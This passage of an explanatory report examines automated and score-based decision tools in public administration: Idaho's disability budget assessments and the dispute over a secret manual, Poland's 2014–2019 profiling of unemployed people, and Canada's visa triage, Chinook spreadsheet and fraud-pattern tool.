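The two sides settled in 2016, and the court approved the agreement in January 2017. The department promised to replace the formula. According to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*, it also had to let participants copy all their SIB-R papers, including the scoring book, and explain changes better in its notices. The ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* describes a separate court order that gives people a right to see how the department came up with its formulas.

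In the meantime, each person keeps the highest budget they have had since 1 July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The department also pays trained coordinators and brokers to help with appeals. The budget guarantee presumably helps people who joined the programme later less, because they have no budget from before the July 2011 change.

The department chose an assessment called the Supports Intensity Scale – Adult Version (SIS-A) to replace the SIB-R. In 2021 the participants' lawyers asked the department to make the user's manual available to participants in some circumstances. The department was willing, but the SIS-A's creator, the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), refused, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025). The department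 then defended the secrecy in court, explaining that it was doing so only to keep AAIDD from ending the contract.

In August 2023, Judge Candy Dale ruled against the department, requiring it to disclose the manual to participants who asked for it in a budget appeal or find another assessment vendor (Lutz, 2023, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*). According to the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025), the court said that setting budgets with a hidden manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process". The court confirmed the decision in March 2024. AAIDD would no longer work with Idaho, and the department had to look for a different tool.

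The participants had won the right to see the manual, but they lost the assessment it belonged to. Their lawyers accused the department of gambling on a "secret assessment method". Winmill disagreed. Those lawyers had been part of a working group that compared the SIS-A with two other tools, and apparently nobody had thought to ask whether the manual could be made public.

### Still without a new system

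The court had given the department until June 2022 to finish. In a letter that February, the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare (2022) told participants that it would start using the SIS-A on 1 May. It then postponed the change, partly because a condition of federal pandemic funding would have required it to run the old and new assessments side by side.

In March 2025 Winmill held the department in contempt of court. He faulted it for deciding on its own to delay, without looking for money to run both assessments or asking the court for more time, but not for choosing the SIS-A. He called part of the decision "a close call" and ordered the department to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026), written for state senators that January, attributes the postponement to concerns that the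 participants' lawyers raised in late spring 2022. It omits the department's own decision to wait, and Winmill dates the dispute over the manual to 2021.

In November 2024 the court appointed Ruby Moore, who runs a disability rights organisation in Georgia, as special master. A special master is an outside expert who helps the two sides carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. Moore has to consult the people who use the programme, and the new assessment is supposed to be one they can understand. By September 2025 the department had narrowed the choice to three tools, according to the Idaho Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Community NOW!* (2025). Adults with disabilities and parents were to rate them in October, and the council expected a decision by the end of the year.

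The final recommendation did not come until 23 February 2026, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *What's New*. The January overview had described the department as "back to square one" and suggested withdrawing money that legislators approved in 2022 for improved services under the abandoned model. Together with another cut, this would leave rates for residential support providers 10 per cent lower than in September 2025. On 21 October 2026 the department published information about a pilot of "LON", apparently the new assessment. More than fifteen years had passed since it changed the formula and sent out notices that did not explain why people's budgets had fallen.

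## Who decided in Poland: the clerk, the score or the ministry?

From 2014 to 2019, clerks at Polish job centres used a points score to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles, which determined what help each person could apply for. Unlike the assessors in Arkansas and Idaho, the clerks could change the result the software produced, but they almost always accepted it.

Poland had more than 2 million registered unemployed people and little help to offer them when the labour ministry began work on the system in 2012. In 2011 fewer than 13 in 100 took part in any employment programme, such as training or subsidised work. The law gave priority to groups such as the young, the old, single parents and the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90 per cent of the unemployed, so in practice clerks chose whom to help, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur explain in *Politics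 and algorithmic articulation of law* (2025). The paper compares the scoring formula with the law behind it, and reconstructs the formula's development from the ministry's internal documents and interviews with 12 people who took part in it.

### Twenty-four questions and three profiles

Job centres already had answers on file for 8 of the 24 questions, including a person's age, sex and education. The clerk entered the other 16 during an interview, choosing each from a fixed list. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and more points meant worse prospects of finding work. The software added up the points under two headings, a person's "distance from the labour market" and their readiness to work. It multiplied the sums by coefficients and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

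People with the fewest points went into profile I, which mostly gave them job offers. They could get training or money to start a business only if the job centre thought their case justified it. Profile II offered the widest range of help, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs, but people in it could lose all their entitlements if they did not cooperate.

People with the most points were put in profile III, which excluded them from all the regular programmes. They could get only outsourced services and two kinds of optional programme. Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights organisation, found that 40 of 104 randomly chosen job centres had started neither kind. However, people in profile III no longer had to look for work and still got the free health insurance that comes with registering as unemployed in Poland. Someone too ill to work might well have preferred this, but it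 was no use to someone who wanted a training course.

### One applicant's points

The points for individual answers were secret at first, but *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person* (2020), an article by the Warsaw sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, lists many of them. The following example uses an invented applicant and, except where marked, real points.

She is 52, lives in a remote village, left school after lower-secondary level and has been out of work for more than two years. She gets 5 points for her age, 1 for being a woman, 8 for her education, 6 for the time out of work and 5 for living in the village. These add up to 25 points for distance from the labour market. Suppose her skills, work experience and similar matters add another 15, an invented figure, for a total of 40.

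Her next answers are scored for readiness. She registered mainly to get health insurance (4 points) and would not have registered if she had been insured another way (4). She has not prepared a CV in the past month (4). She would take a job at the minimum wage, but only under certain conditions (1), and she wants to work to support her family (1). If her other answers add no points, she has 14 points for readiness and 54 altogether.

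Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska give the cut-offs for a simple total out of a possible 155. More than 22 points meant profile II and more than 59 meant profile III, so her 54 points put her in profile II, assuming she can start work immediately. If she can instead start as soon as somebody is able to look after her mother, the clerk could tick "immediately, but under certain conditions" or "I'm not able to tell", and she would not see which. The second answer is worth 8 points, which would bring her to 62 and put her in profile III.

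The simple total also leaves out the coefficients. If readiness points were multiplied by 1.5, again an invented number, her original 14 would become 21 and her total would be 61. The same answers would then put her in profile III.

The score came from addition and multiplication, using points that people had agreed on in meetings. Published work has repeatedly called the system artificial intelligence, which it was not. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point to a 2020 article by Kuziemski and Misuraca that made this mistake. *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making* also makes it, presenting the Polish system as an AI whose recommendations clerks rarely question. The error matters because it suggests that the system was too complex to explain. Anyone with the table of points could have checked the woman's score on paper, but the ministry would not release the table.

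### From the statute to a list of answers

Under the statute, the profile was supposed to set out the help appropriate to a person's needs. A ministerial regulation listed fifteen factors to consider, such as age, disability, commitment to looking for work and reasons for registering, but did not set their weights. Job centres were free to weigh them case by case, and Polish courts later read the rules the same way.

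The questionnaire left the clerk much less room for judgment. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the clerk had to choose one main reason. Wanting job offers or training carried no penalty. Wanting unemployment benefit carried a penalty of 2 points, health insurance 4, help from social services 5 and a pre-retirement benefit 8. People had a legal right to register for health insurance, yet doing so counted as evidence that they were less employable.

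Another factor in the regulation was readiness to adapt to the demands of the labour market. In the questionnaire, this became a question about what people were able to do to improve their chances. Possible answers included moving house, going abroad, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, and working without a contract. Working without a contract contradicted the Polish Labour Code, which requires a written one. The law could not make an unemployed person accept any of the other three. The ministry's handbook for clerks treated every answer except "I'm not prepared to do anything" as a sign of the right attitude.

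The question about what made it hard to find work had 22 possible answers, but none for homelessness or a criminal record.

The ministry's team finished the questionnaire before parliament passed the law, so the dates don't support putting all this down to the difficulty of turning a vague law into precise instructions. The team had a first version of the questions and points on 31 January 2013, tested a draft in 24 job centres that summer and had a final version in December. The ministry published its draft of the regulation on 30 December, and parliament passed the statute in March 2014. One member of the team recalled that they had no outline of the law, so "we did some things a bit in the dark". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur conclude that the questionnaire probably shaped the regulation more than the other way round.

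### A split chosen in advance

The ministry also decided in advance how many people should be in each profile. According to an internal report from 2013, the shares should be "as close as possible to a 20–60–20 ratio", with 60 per cent in profile II. The team tested versions of the formula on data from the pilot until it got this result. It did not analyse what people in each group needed, or estimate their chances of finding a job, which is how other countries usually build such tools. Whether 54 points put the woman in the example into profile II or profile III therefore depended partly on how many people the ministry wanted in each.

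In 2015, months after the law took effect, the ministry changed the target to 15–70–15. It estimated that this would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people. Neither parliament nor the public knew about either ratio.

In Poland, a team of ministry staff and employees of eight job centres wrote the questions and settled most of the points by discussion and, according to people who were there, dispute. A statistician joined later, with the narrow job of making the questionnaire more reliable and adjusting the formula to produce the split. The important choices had already been made by then, mostly by the ministry's management and its labour market department. This does not quite match Bovens and Zouridis's prediction that discretion would pass from front-line officials to the people who design the software.

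The ministry had good reasons to want this power. Local governments had run the job centres since 2000, and the ministry could not tell them whom to help, but it could write the software that all of them had to use. The formula also cut the share of unemployed people who had priority for the programmes from about 90 per cent to 60 per cent, and later 70 per cent, without anyone having to announce that money was short. Some members of the team told the researchers that they saw the formula as a way around laws they thought were bad but could not get changed. They particularly disliked the link between registration and health insurance.

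A ministry can properly ration a small budget, and a fixed share for each group is one way to do it. But the statute promised help according to need, not by quota. If the ministry had proposed the quota openly, parliament could have accepted it or voted for more money.

It is unclear how far the finding applies elsewhere. Poland's formula was simple enough for civil servants to write themselves, and the ministry apparently had them do so to save money. When an agency buys software from a vendor, as Arkansas did, programmers can make important choices or mistakes that the agency doesn't notice.

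The ministry did not get the split it wanted either. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from a German internet research institute, gives the actual shares as 2 per cent in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III. The last figure is more than double the 15 per cent the ministry was by then aiming for. The pilot data may not have represented the whole country well. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that the statistical work fell short of basic standards in data quality and in the choice and use of the model. Clerks may also not have entered answers in the way the designers expected.

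### What the clerks did

Clerks could accept the proposed profile without explanation, but to change it they had to type in a justification, and the software displayed a warning that it registered all changes. *Poland*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, reports that in early statistics clerks overrode just under 1 in 100 results. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018) gives the ministry's own early figure as 0.58 per cent. The rate later rose but stayed below 4 per cent.

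Clerks knew that they could disagree, and 49.3 per cent of them had changed a profile at least once by the early count. But they had very little time. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for every clerk doing this work. The average profiling interview that December took 5.2 minutes, about 20 seconds for each question the clerk was supposed to ask. In 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. Writing a justification for a change would have taken up a good part of the next person's interview. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks also feared what their supervisors would do if somebody later questioned the change.

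Two further studies looked at why clerks so rarely overruled the software. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) used interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks were reluctant to override results even though they were critical of the algorithm. Government policy and conditions inside the job centres helped explain this, and some clerks worked around the system without openly correcting it. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) combined qualitative and quantitative methods and sorted the influences on clerks into four types, relating to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. Both studies suggest that a clerk can think a result is wrong and still have sensible reasons to leave it alone, whereas earlier research had mostly attributed over-reliance on software to the limits of human thinking.

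Clerks worked around the software before it calculated anything. The ministry advised them not to show people the questionnaire or the possible answers, so the clerk asked an open question and decided which answer came closest. Clerks sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer. For a homeless man, one clerk would tick "too much competition" if she thought his lack of an address put employers off, and "lack of job-seeking skills" if the problem was personal hygiene. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

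The HIIG article describes three ways in which clerks used the system. Some treated the computer's result as final, some treated it as one part of a broader assessment, and others adjusted the profile to the unemployed person's expectations. If a clerk adjusted the profile by choosing different answers, the software recorded an ordinary score that the clerk had accepted. The override rate therefore left out some of the decisions clerks made.

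None of the published figures show how often clerks adjusted answers. Interviews can establish that it happened, but the researchers could not compare what people said with what clerks ticked across thousands of cases. Adjusting answers gave clerks only limited control. A clerk with five minutes and a target profile in mind could influence the result, but she was partly guessing because she had no official table of points. She also had no say over the cut-offs or what each profile offered.

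This hidden discretion could help or hurt the unemployed person. A sympathetic clerk might tick the answers that led to a training course. A clerk who thought someone was lazy could record a lack of motivation, and the person would have no chance to object. One interviewee did not know about the profiling until the clerk started asking questions, did not know the result, and asked the researcher what the profiles were.

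### Equal treatment and "picking raisins"

The ministry justified profiling by arguing that the old system had been unfair. Clerks in different towns applied different criteria, and critics said they favoured people who would have found work anyway, a practice known as creaming. A common questionnaire was meant to treat people the same everywhere, and directing most of the help to profile II was meant to stop job centres from spending it on the most employable. In a 2015 report, the ministry said the algorithm's prompts had significantly reduced differences in clerks' criteria and decisions.

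That may be true of the profiles. For the first time, all clerks had the same questions and the same points. But the interviews show that clerks could record the same answer differently, and a standard form can hide such differences as well as remove them.

The evidence on creaming is less favourable to the ministry. The same reform tied bonus money for job centres to how many people found work after a programme. This gave staff a reason to use the exception that allowed training for people in profile I. One manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska about urging employees to do this, called it picking raisins and said, "You cannot help everyone." Meanwhile, the people hardest to place were now formally shut out of most programmes. One clerk saw profile III as a relief because "I don't have to take care of them". Some job centres saw these people only twice a year.

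Clerks believed that many people in profile III wanted only health insurance and would be glad to be left alone, which was surely true of some. But age, sex, education, disability, time out of work and living in a remote village could together give a person as many as 30 points, half the number needed for profile III, regardless of how much they wanted to work.

### The fight over the points

An online magazine, *Dziennik Internautów*, published the ministry's leaked handbook in 2014. The handbook explained the questionnaire but left out the points for each answer. In July 2015 Panoptykon asked the ministry for the points and the cut-offs, and the ministry replied that this was not public information. It had long justified the secrecy by arguing that unemployed people would manipulate their answers if they knew the scoring.

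Panoptykon went to the administrative court in Warsaw, arguing that the scoring rules determined how an office handled people's cases and that Polish law makes such information public. In April 2016, the court's judgment (Wojewódzki Sąd Administracyjny w Warszawie, *II SAB/Wa 1012/15*) gave the ministry 14 days from receiving the final ruling to deal with the request, but did not find that its earlier failure to do so was a gross breach of the law. The ministry then handed over the points, and Panoptykon published them.

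AlgorithmWatch reports that publication helped unemployed people to understand the system and, in some cases, to game it. The ministry's fear therefore had some basis, though it would have had less if the score had relied on facts that a job centre could check. People who knew the points could not change their age, but they could easily tell a clerk that they wanted to work for personal development, which carried no penalty, rather than because other people expected it of them, which carried a penalty of 6 points.

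### Nothing to appeal against

Knowing the points did not let people dispute their profile. According to Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016), they could ask for a new profile only if their life situation had changed, not because the clerk had made a mistake. Anyone who refused to be profiled lost their unemployed status and the health insurance that came with it.

Poland's Ombudsman took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal in December 2016, arguing mainly that people had no adequate way to challenge a profile and that the statute let the minister decide what personal data job centres could use.

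According to the full judgment, published in Polish by the Trybunał Konstytucyjny (2018), the minister argued that profiling did not restrict anyone's rights, that the help was voluntary, and that people could apply for a new profile at any time, which is hard to reconcile with Panoptykon's account. The minister also argued that an appeal would not work, because the appeal body would have to judge an unrecorded conversation. This argument is weak because the software stored the answers that the clerk had ticked. Showing people those answers would have been enough to reveal many mistakes, which could then have been corrected.

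The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, disagreed and described profiling as a technical step that did not finally settle anyone's rights. A person who lost unemployed status could appeal against that decision, and a court could then examine the profiling. On this view, a person whom a clerk put in profile III had nothing to appeal against, because no official had yet decided anything. Yet the profile already barred that person from regular training courses. The Ombudsman had received complaints from people whose profile excluded them from help that their job centre offered.

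The Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. According to the English version of its ruling, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, the constitution did not require a separate appeal against a profile. But the Tribunal upheld the Ombudsman's second complaint, finding that parliament had wrongly left rules about what personal data the state may collect to a ministerial regulation instead of putting them in a statute. It gave the authorities 12 months before the provision lapsed.

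By then, 44 per cent of job centres had said in the government's own evaluation that profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The Supreme Audit Office, which checks public spending, found the system ineffective and called the exclusion of people in profile III discriminatory. It also noted that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to be placed in that profile.

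The government abolished profiling in 2019, although the Tribunal's ruling did not require it to go that far. Parliament could instead have copied the list of data from the regulation into the statute and kept the same questions, points and cut-offs. As Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur point out, the gap between the law and the formula would then have remained as wide.

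## How do sorting and summary tools shape visa decisions in Canada?

Canadian visa officers never see a proposed refusal, according to Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), whereas clerks in Polish job centres saw a proposed profile on the screen and could change it. IRCC issues visas and permits, selects permanent residents and grants citizenship. Its software sorts applications, approves part of some applications and lays out information for officers to read. Mach (2026) reported in *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers* that the department had 2.1 million applications pending at the end of 2025.

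Public debate has often mixed up three of IRCC's tools. A triage system sorts visitor-visa applications and confirms that the routine ones meet one of the two requirements for a visa. Chinook is a spreadsheet that shows an officer the details of many applications at once. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool searches past cases for patterns of fraud. IRCC used machine learning for the triage system and the fraud tool, but says Chinook does not use it.

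### From old decisions to a fast track

A visitor has to pass two tests, eligibility and admissibility. Eligibility depends mainly on whether the person will leave Canada when the visit ends. Admissibility covers security and criminal record checks. The triage system applies only to eligibility.

IRCC began in 2018 with online applications from China and India. McEvenue and Mann (2021), an IRCC director and a government lawyer, describe the project in *Developing guidance for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*. The department chose visitor visas because there were many applications, the data were good, and a mistake would harm the applicant less than in a permanent residence case. Its data scientists examined more than 180,000 applications that the Beijing office had decided between 2015 and 2017, and looked for the factors that had led officers to approve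 almost unanimously.

They did this with a decision tree. The software split the old applications by one fact about the applicant, then split each group by another, until the outcome within each group was fairly predictable. Each path through the tree is an if-then rule. In *Fair Process*, a master's thesis drawing on documents released under access-to-information law, the immigration lawyer Will Tao (2025) reports that the Chinese model had 5 rules for Tier 1, the easiest group, and 159 for Tiers 2 and 3. IRCC required a 99 per cent approval rate for Tier 1 and built the Chinese Tier 3 around a refusal rate of 40 per cent. If that was the cut-off, some people in the worst tier still had a better than even chance of a visa.

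A senior officer approved the rules before the department used them. A new application then goes through these steps:

1. Rules that officers wrote from experience and past statistics pick out files that need a full review, such as those of people travelling with a child.
2. The rules from the decision tree sort the remaining files into the three tiers.
3. In Tier 1, the software approves eligibility, and an officer checks admissibility and makes the final decision.
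4. In Tiers 2 and 3, an officer assesses both eligibility and admissibility.

Suppose a retired teacher in Shanghai, who has visited Canada before, wants to see her daughter in Toronto. If she travels alone, her application may well be placed in Tier 1, where no officer considers whether she means to go home. If she brings her grandson, the rule about children sends her file to an officer who must consider that question, even though her savings, pension and flat in Shanghai are the same.

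A list of 164 rules is long but readable, and anyone who had it could work out how the rules applied to the teacher's file. But the rules are not public, so she would not know that bringing the boy had changed how IRCC handled her application.

By the time McEvenue and Mann wrote, the system had sorted more than 160,000 applications and approved eligibility in over 55,000. Each day officers fully reviewed a random 10 per cent of the cases the system had processed, and they agreed with its decisions 99.5 per cent of the time. Because the system can only approve, this check finds applicants who were wrongly approved but does not count those who should have been fast-tracked and were not.

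Officers can assess simple files for eligibility 87 per cent faster with the system, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). But applicants do not necessarily wait much less. Tao interprets a 2023 report by Canada's Auditor General on a similar system for spouses already in Canada as showing only a minor difference in processing times between automated and manual cases.

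In January 2022 IRCC updated both models and added a third for visitors from all other countries. Its *Uses of technology across the department* now lists nine models under the heading "Automated decision making", several of which use only rules that officers wrote. In two programmes, the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, the software can also give the final approval, but none of the nine models can refuse an applicant.

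### What an officer can tell from the sorting

IRCC's published impact assessment states that officers do not know the triage result, but Tao points out that they can work out part of it. An officer who has to assess eligibility knows that the file was not automatically approved, so it must be in Tier 2 or 3 or have met one of the officers' own rules.

This is real information about the applicant, though not much. Suppose officers would have approved 80 per cent of the first 160,000 applications, or 128,000 (the 80 per cent is an invented figure). If all 55,000 fast-tracked applications were approved, 73,000 approvals would remain among the other 105,000, or about 70 per cent. Officers would then approve a smaller share of the files they assess in full, without having become any stricter. After a few years of this, an officer could easily come to expect something wrong with every file.

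Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) knows that officers may treat the lack of automatic approval as a reason to refuse an application. *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), an IRCC briefing note for the minister, says officers are taught in training not to do this, but it gives no evidence of how well the training works.

It is less clear whether officers can tell Tier 2 from Tier 3. The system also helps assign the harder files, and if an office gave its Tier 3 files to the same few officers, they would probably notice which tier they were getting. For visitors who want to extend their stay, IRCC says it sorts non-routine cases using only rules developed with officers, so a prediction learned from past refusals should not affect that sorting.

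In at least one pilot, which ran from April to October 2021, a model sorted simple spousal sponsorship cases into a "Green Bin" and complex ones into a "Standard Bin", according to Meurrens Law's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, a law firm's account based partly on released documents. The model produced reports for officers to use in deciding eligibility, and IRCC deleted the reports afterwards.

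Meurrens Law has also posted approval rates for each visitor-visa tier up to January 2020. These rates cannot show whether the sorting influences officers, because IRCC designed the tiers to separate likely approvals from likely refusals. The rates should differ even if every officer ignores the tiers.

### Chinook

Officers and technical staff at IRCC built Chinook in Microsoft Excel because the official case system was slow to load, especially in offices abroad. They began using it in March 2018. Most immigration lawyers first heard of it in 2021, when the government filed an affidavit by Andie Daponte, an IRCC director, in the case of Abigail Ocran, a Ghanaian whose study permit application the department had refused.

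Chinook copies details such as age, citizenship, marital status and purpose of visit from the official system into a spreadsheet that shows many applicants on one screen. An assistant can add a summary of an applicant's finances and travel history for the officer who decides. Daponte testified that the officer must still review everything, but Chinook does not record whether the officer opens the original documents, as Balakrishnan (2021) reported in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*.

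The Chinook spreadsheet can also flag applications that match keywords and risk indicators chosen by officers in the field. Some flags help the applicant, for instance by marking a trip to a wedding as urgent. IRCC withholds the keywords because it says publishing them could encourage fraud (*Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making*, 2024). In testimony to a parliamentary committee, available on openparliament.ca, the legal scholar Gideon Christian said the department had withheld other parts of Chinook under an exemption for international affairs and defence, and asked why an ordinary spreadsheet would need one.

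When an officer decides to refuse an application, Chinook's "notes generator" lists possible reasons and suggests wording for the ones the officer picks. Chinook also displays a message instructing officers to write an individual note if the suggested one does not fit. In Ocran's case, the officer gave two reasons that seem to conflict: her connection to the person paying for her studies was too remote, and her family ties to Canada made it doubtful that she would leave. The person paying was her mother's brother, who lived in Canada. Both reasons could in theory be true, but an officer who believed that would normally explain why. An officer who picks reasons from a list can select both without noticing the conflict.

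IRCC told officers to delete the spreadsheets every day, citing privacy. Before deleting them, officers copy the reasons and any flags into the official system, but not their working notes. Nobody can later reconstruct what the officer had on the screen, so it is hard to prove whether Chinook affected a decision.

The department maintains that Chinook neither makes nor recommends decisions and does not lead to less thorough reviews. In a sample of overseas offices in December 2020, it found efficiency gains of 18 to 30 per cent, which it attributes partly to shorter loading times. Shorter loading times surely explain part of the gain, but officers would also have worked faster if they had skipped the documents, so the gain is not evidence that reviews were thorough.

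The Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the federal rules on automated decisions, was less sure that Chinook only displayed information. Tao found that it had told IRCC that the tool's risk flags might count as automated decision-making.

### Patterns of fraud

The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which IRCC launched in 2023, uses machine learning to find patterns in cases where officers have confirmed that an applicant tried to misuse a programme, for example with forged documents. The department uses these patterns to select new applications for further checks. IRCC says that the tool does not automatically red-flag files and that its results do not go directly to the officers who decide. It presents this separation as a safeguard against officers refusing applicants simply because software singled them out.

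Of the three tools, this one has the clearest barrier between the software and the deciding officer, but information may still get through. An officer would presumably notice that a colleague had verified an applicant's bank statement, and might wonder why. Tao also suspects a link between the tool's patterns and the risk indicators in Chinook, while IRCC says that its analytics systems operate independently of Chinook. An applicant raised the point in the Federal Court, which found that risk indicators had no bearing on that case.

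A tool that learns from confirmed fraud also depends on which applications officers check, since they can confirm fraud only in those. If they have checked students from one country more often than others, the tool will find more patterns among them, even if those students are no more dishonest.

### "Informed, not led to conclusions"

IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published in February 2026, states that the department's tools do not refuse applications or recommend refusing them. The briefing note from the same month adds that trained officers make all refusals and are accountable for them. According to the strategy, IRCC has used its method of turning model results into if-then rules, which managers approved in 2017, to assess more than 7 million applications across several programmes since then. That figure covers every application sorted, including those that went to an officer,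 so it is not the number of automated approvals.

One of the twelve principles in IRCC's 2021 internal handbook, the *Policy Playbook on Automated Support for Decision-making*, is that "officers should be informed, not led to conclusions", as quoted by Tao. This is harder to satisfy than the promise about refusals, because software can lead an officer to a conclusion without recommending anything, by placing a flag next to a name or leaving a favourable fact out of a summary. The 2026 strategy is stricter than the handbook about "black box" algorithms. The handbook allowed them as long as they were not the sole basis of a decision, while the strategy tells staff to avoid using them to make decisions on applications.

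Tao and two other immigration lawyers, Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed and Karina Juma, think the department has never properly answered the question the handbook raised. In October 2025, they and colleagues launched a non-profit, the AI Monitor for Immigration in Canada and Internationally (AIMICI), to watch how governments use such tools. According to Mach, Juma argues that if sorting or presentation leads an officer to a different outcome than they would otherwise have reached, the software has in effect made a recommendation. Juma calls the strategy a good start, but says it describes the tools without explaining how officers use them.

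McEvenue and Mann had made a similar distinction from inside the government. They placed tools on a scale that starts with pure sorting, where the officer learns only how complex a file is, and moves to sorting with a synopsis, sorting with a recommendation, and full automation. They argued that the further along the scale a tool is, the more care the department must take to keep the process fair. They also wrote that an officer who sees a flag should still review the whole file. Juma would say that tools early on the scale can have the same effect as later ones.

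That is plausible, but AIMICI has little direct evidence of what officers do. The lawyers' evidence is mostly refusals. Ziaie Moayyed, who has represented several hundred applicants over a couple of years, describes complete applications that received generic refusals unrelated to the evidence. Cassandra Fultz, who also works in immigration, often sees refusals stating only that the purpose of travel "is not consistent with a temporary stay", according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. People whom IRCC has approved have no reason to hire these practitioners, so the practitioners' files cannot show how common such refusals are. The files are still good evidence that IRCC sends refusals that leave applicants unable to tell what was wrong.

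Ziaie Moayyed thinks that officers who see a high-risk flag start looking for reasons to refuse, but in thousands of cases she has found risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times. IRCC says that any flag on an application would appear in those notes. Either the official record is incomplete, or flags are too rare to explain most of the generic refusals, which would make the notes generator a more likely cause.

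### Workload, policy and the refusal rate

IRCC refused 31 per cent of study-permit applications in 2016, 33 per cent in 2017, 34 per cent in 2018, 40 per cent in 2019 and 53 per cent in 2020. Ocran's lawyer put these figures to Daponte and blamed Chinook for the rise. Daponte did not answer, on the advice of a government lawyer.

The rise in refusals only loosely matches the timing of Chinook's rollout. Chinook arrived in March 2018, and the refusal rate rose by one percentage point that year. The larger rise in 2019 coincided with the tool's spread to all offices that July. But overseas study-permit applications had grown by 222 per cent between 2011 and 2019, and the additional applicants may have had weaker cases. The pandemic disrupted 2020. Using Chinook was also optional, and Daponte could not say how many officers used it.

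Workload could lead officers to write generic refusals even without any software. Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend an average of less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. If that average includes fast-tracked files, which need only an admissibility check, officers may spend somewhat longer on the others. But even an officer with three or four minutes would be tempted to use a stock phrase. Ziaie Moayyed blames both technology and pressure to work faster.

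The two causes are hard to separate because the tool changes how much work a refusal takes. Before Chinook, a researcher who had interviewed many visa officers wrote in Canadian Government Executive that refusing an application took more work than approving one, so officers with targets to meet arguably had an incentive to approve. A generator that writes the refusal note weakens that incentive. It could therefore raise the refusal rate without changing an officer's opinion of any applicant, because officers used to approve doubtful applications when time was short. Nobody has published data that would test this.

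Law and policy explain some of the wording. Applicants for a temporary visa must show that they will leave, so close family in Canada can count against them whether an officer works from a spreadsheet or a paper file. Stock phrases were also in use before Chinook. Tao accepts this but says that officers used to add at least some notes about the particular case.

Officers also have new reasons for suspicion. Alota (2026) reports in *AI Reshaping Canada's Immigration Fraud Battle* that IRCC has confirmed finding fraudulent applications made with AI, though it did not disclose how many. Prejudice can also affect decisions without software. In 2022 a parliamentary committee concluded that racial bias was one factor in the low approval rates for French-speaking African students, which had fallen as far as 27 per cent. According to New Canadian Media, no comparable independent review has examined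 whether the triage system produces uneven results.

### What applicants can find out

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares IRCC's impact assessment of the visitor-visa triage with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasised transparency and safeguards. Applicants compared their results to work out the criteria, including how much money they needed in the bank and whether owning property helped. People who post about a visa are probably more likely to have had trouble with it, and their theories may be wrong, but their posts show that the published documents had not answered their questions.

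Yameena Ansari, an immigration lawyer, told New Canadian Media that applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification, and that the records they can request don't clearly show whether automated triage played a role. The teacher from Shanghai could ask for her file and still not learn that her application went to an officer because of a rule about children.

Since July 2025, IRCC has included officers' decision notes with some refusal letters, as it announced in *Explaining application refusals* (2025). Applicants previously had to request these notes and wait for them. Tao welcomes the change cautiously, because the notes leave out whether the officer used Chinook and may explain a stock phrase in the letter only with another stock phrase.

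### Summaries by generative AI

IRCC's statements about generative AI tools are hard to reconcile. The February 2026 briefing note says the department does not allow them "in support of decision-making on client applications", but a few lines later it lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. The strategy mentions internal guidelines for using generative AI in application processing. Early in 2026, the department also gave staff a chatbot, IRCC Assistant, for tasks that include summarising and analysis.

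In the same month as the briefing note, IRCC refused Kémy Adé, the health scientist whose letter listed job duties that were not hers. The Toronto Star, as quoted by Slashdot, reported that the refusal was believed to be the first in which the department explicitly mentioned generative AI. Later that year, IRCC told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application.

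All of these statements can be true if the department separates "processing" from "deciding". An assistant or a program could prepare a summary with generative AI, and the officer could then rely on that summary without breaking the ban, because the officer would not be using the AI directly to decide.

The software may not have invented Adé's duties. Moving2Canada (2026), an immigration advice site, points out that the refusal referred to a different occupation code from the one in her application. A person or a program could therefore have attached a genuine description of someone else's occupation to her file by mistake. In either case, the officer's verification failed to catch the error.

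The strategy lists creating summaries as a low-risk administrative task that is "not part of the decision-making process." But the federal guide counts a decision made with such a summary as partly automated.

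## What must an applicant prove in a Canadian court?

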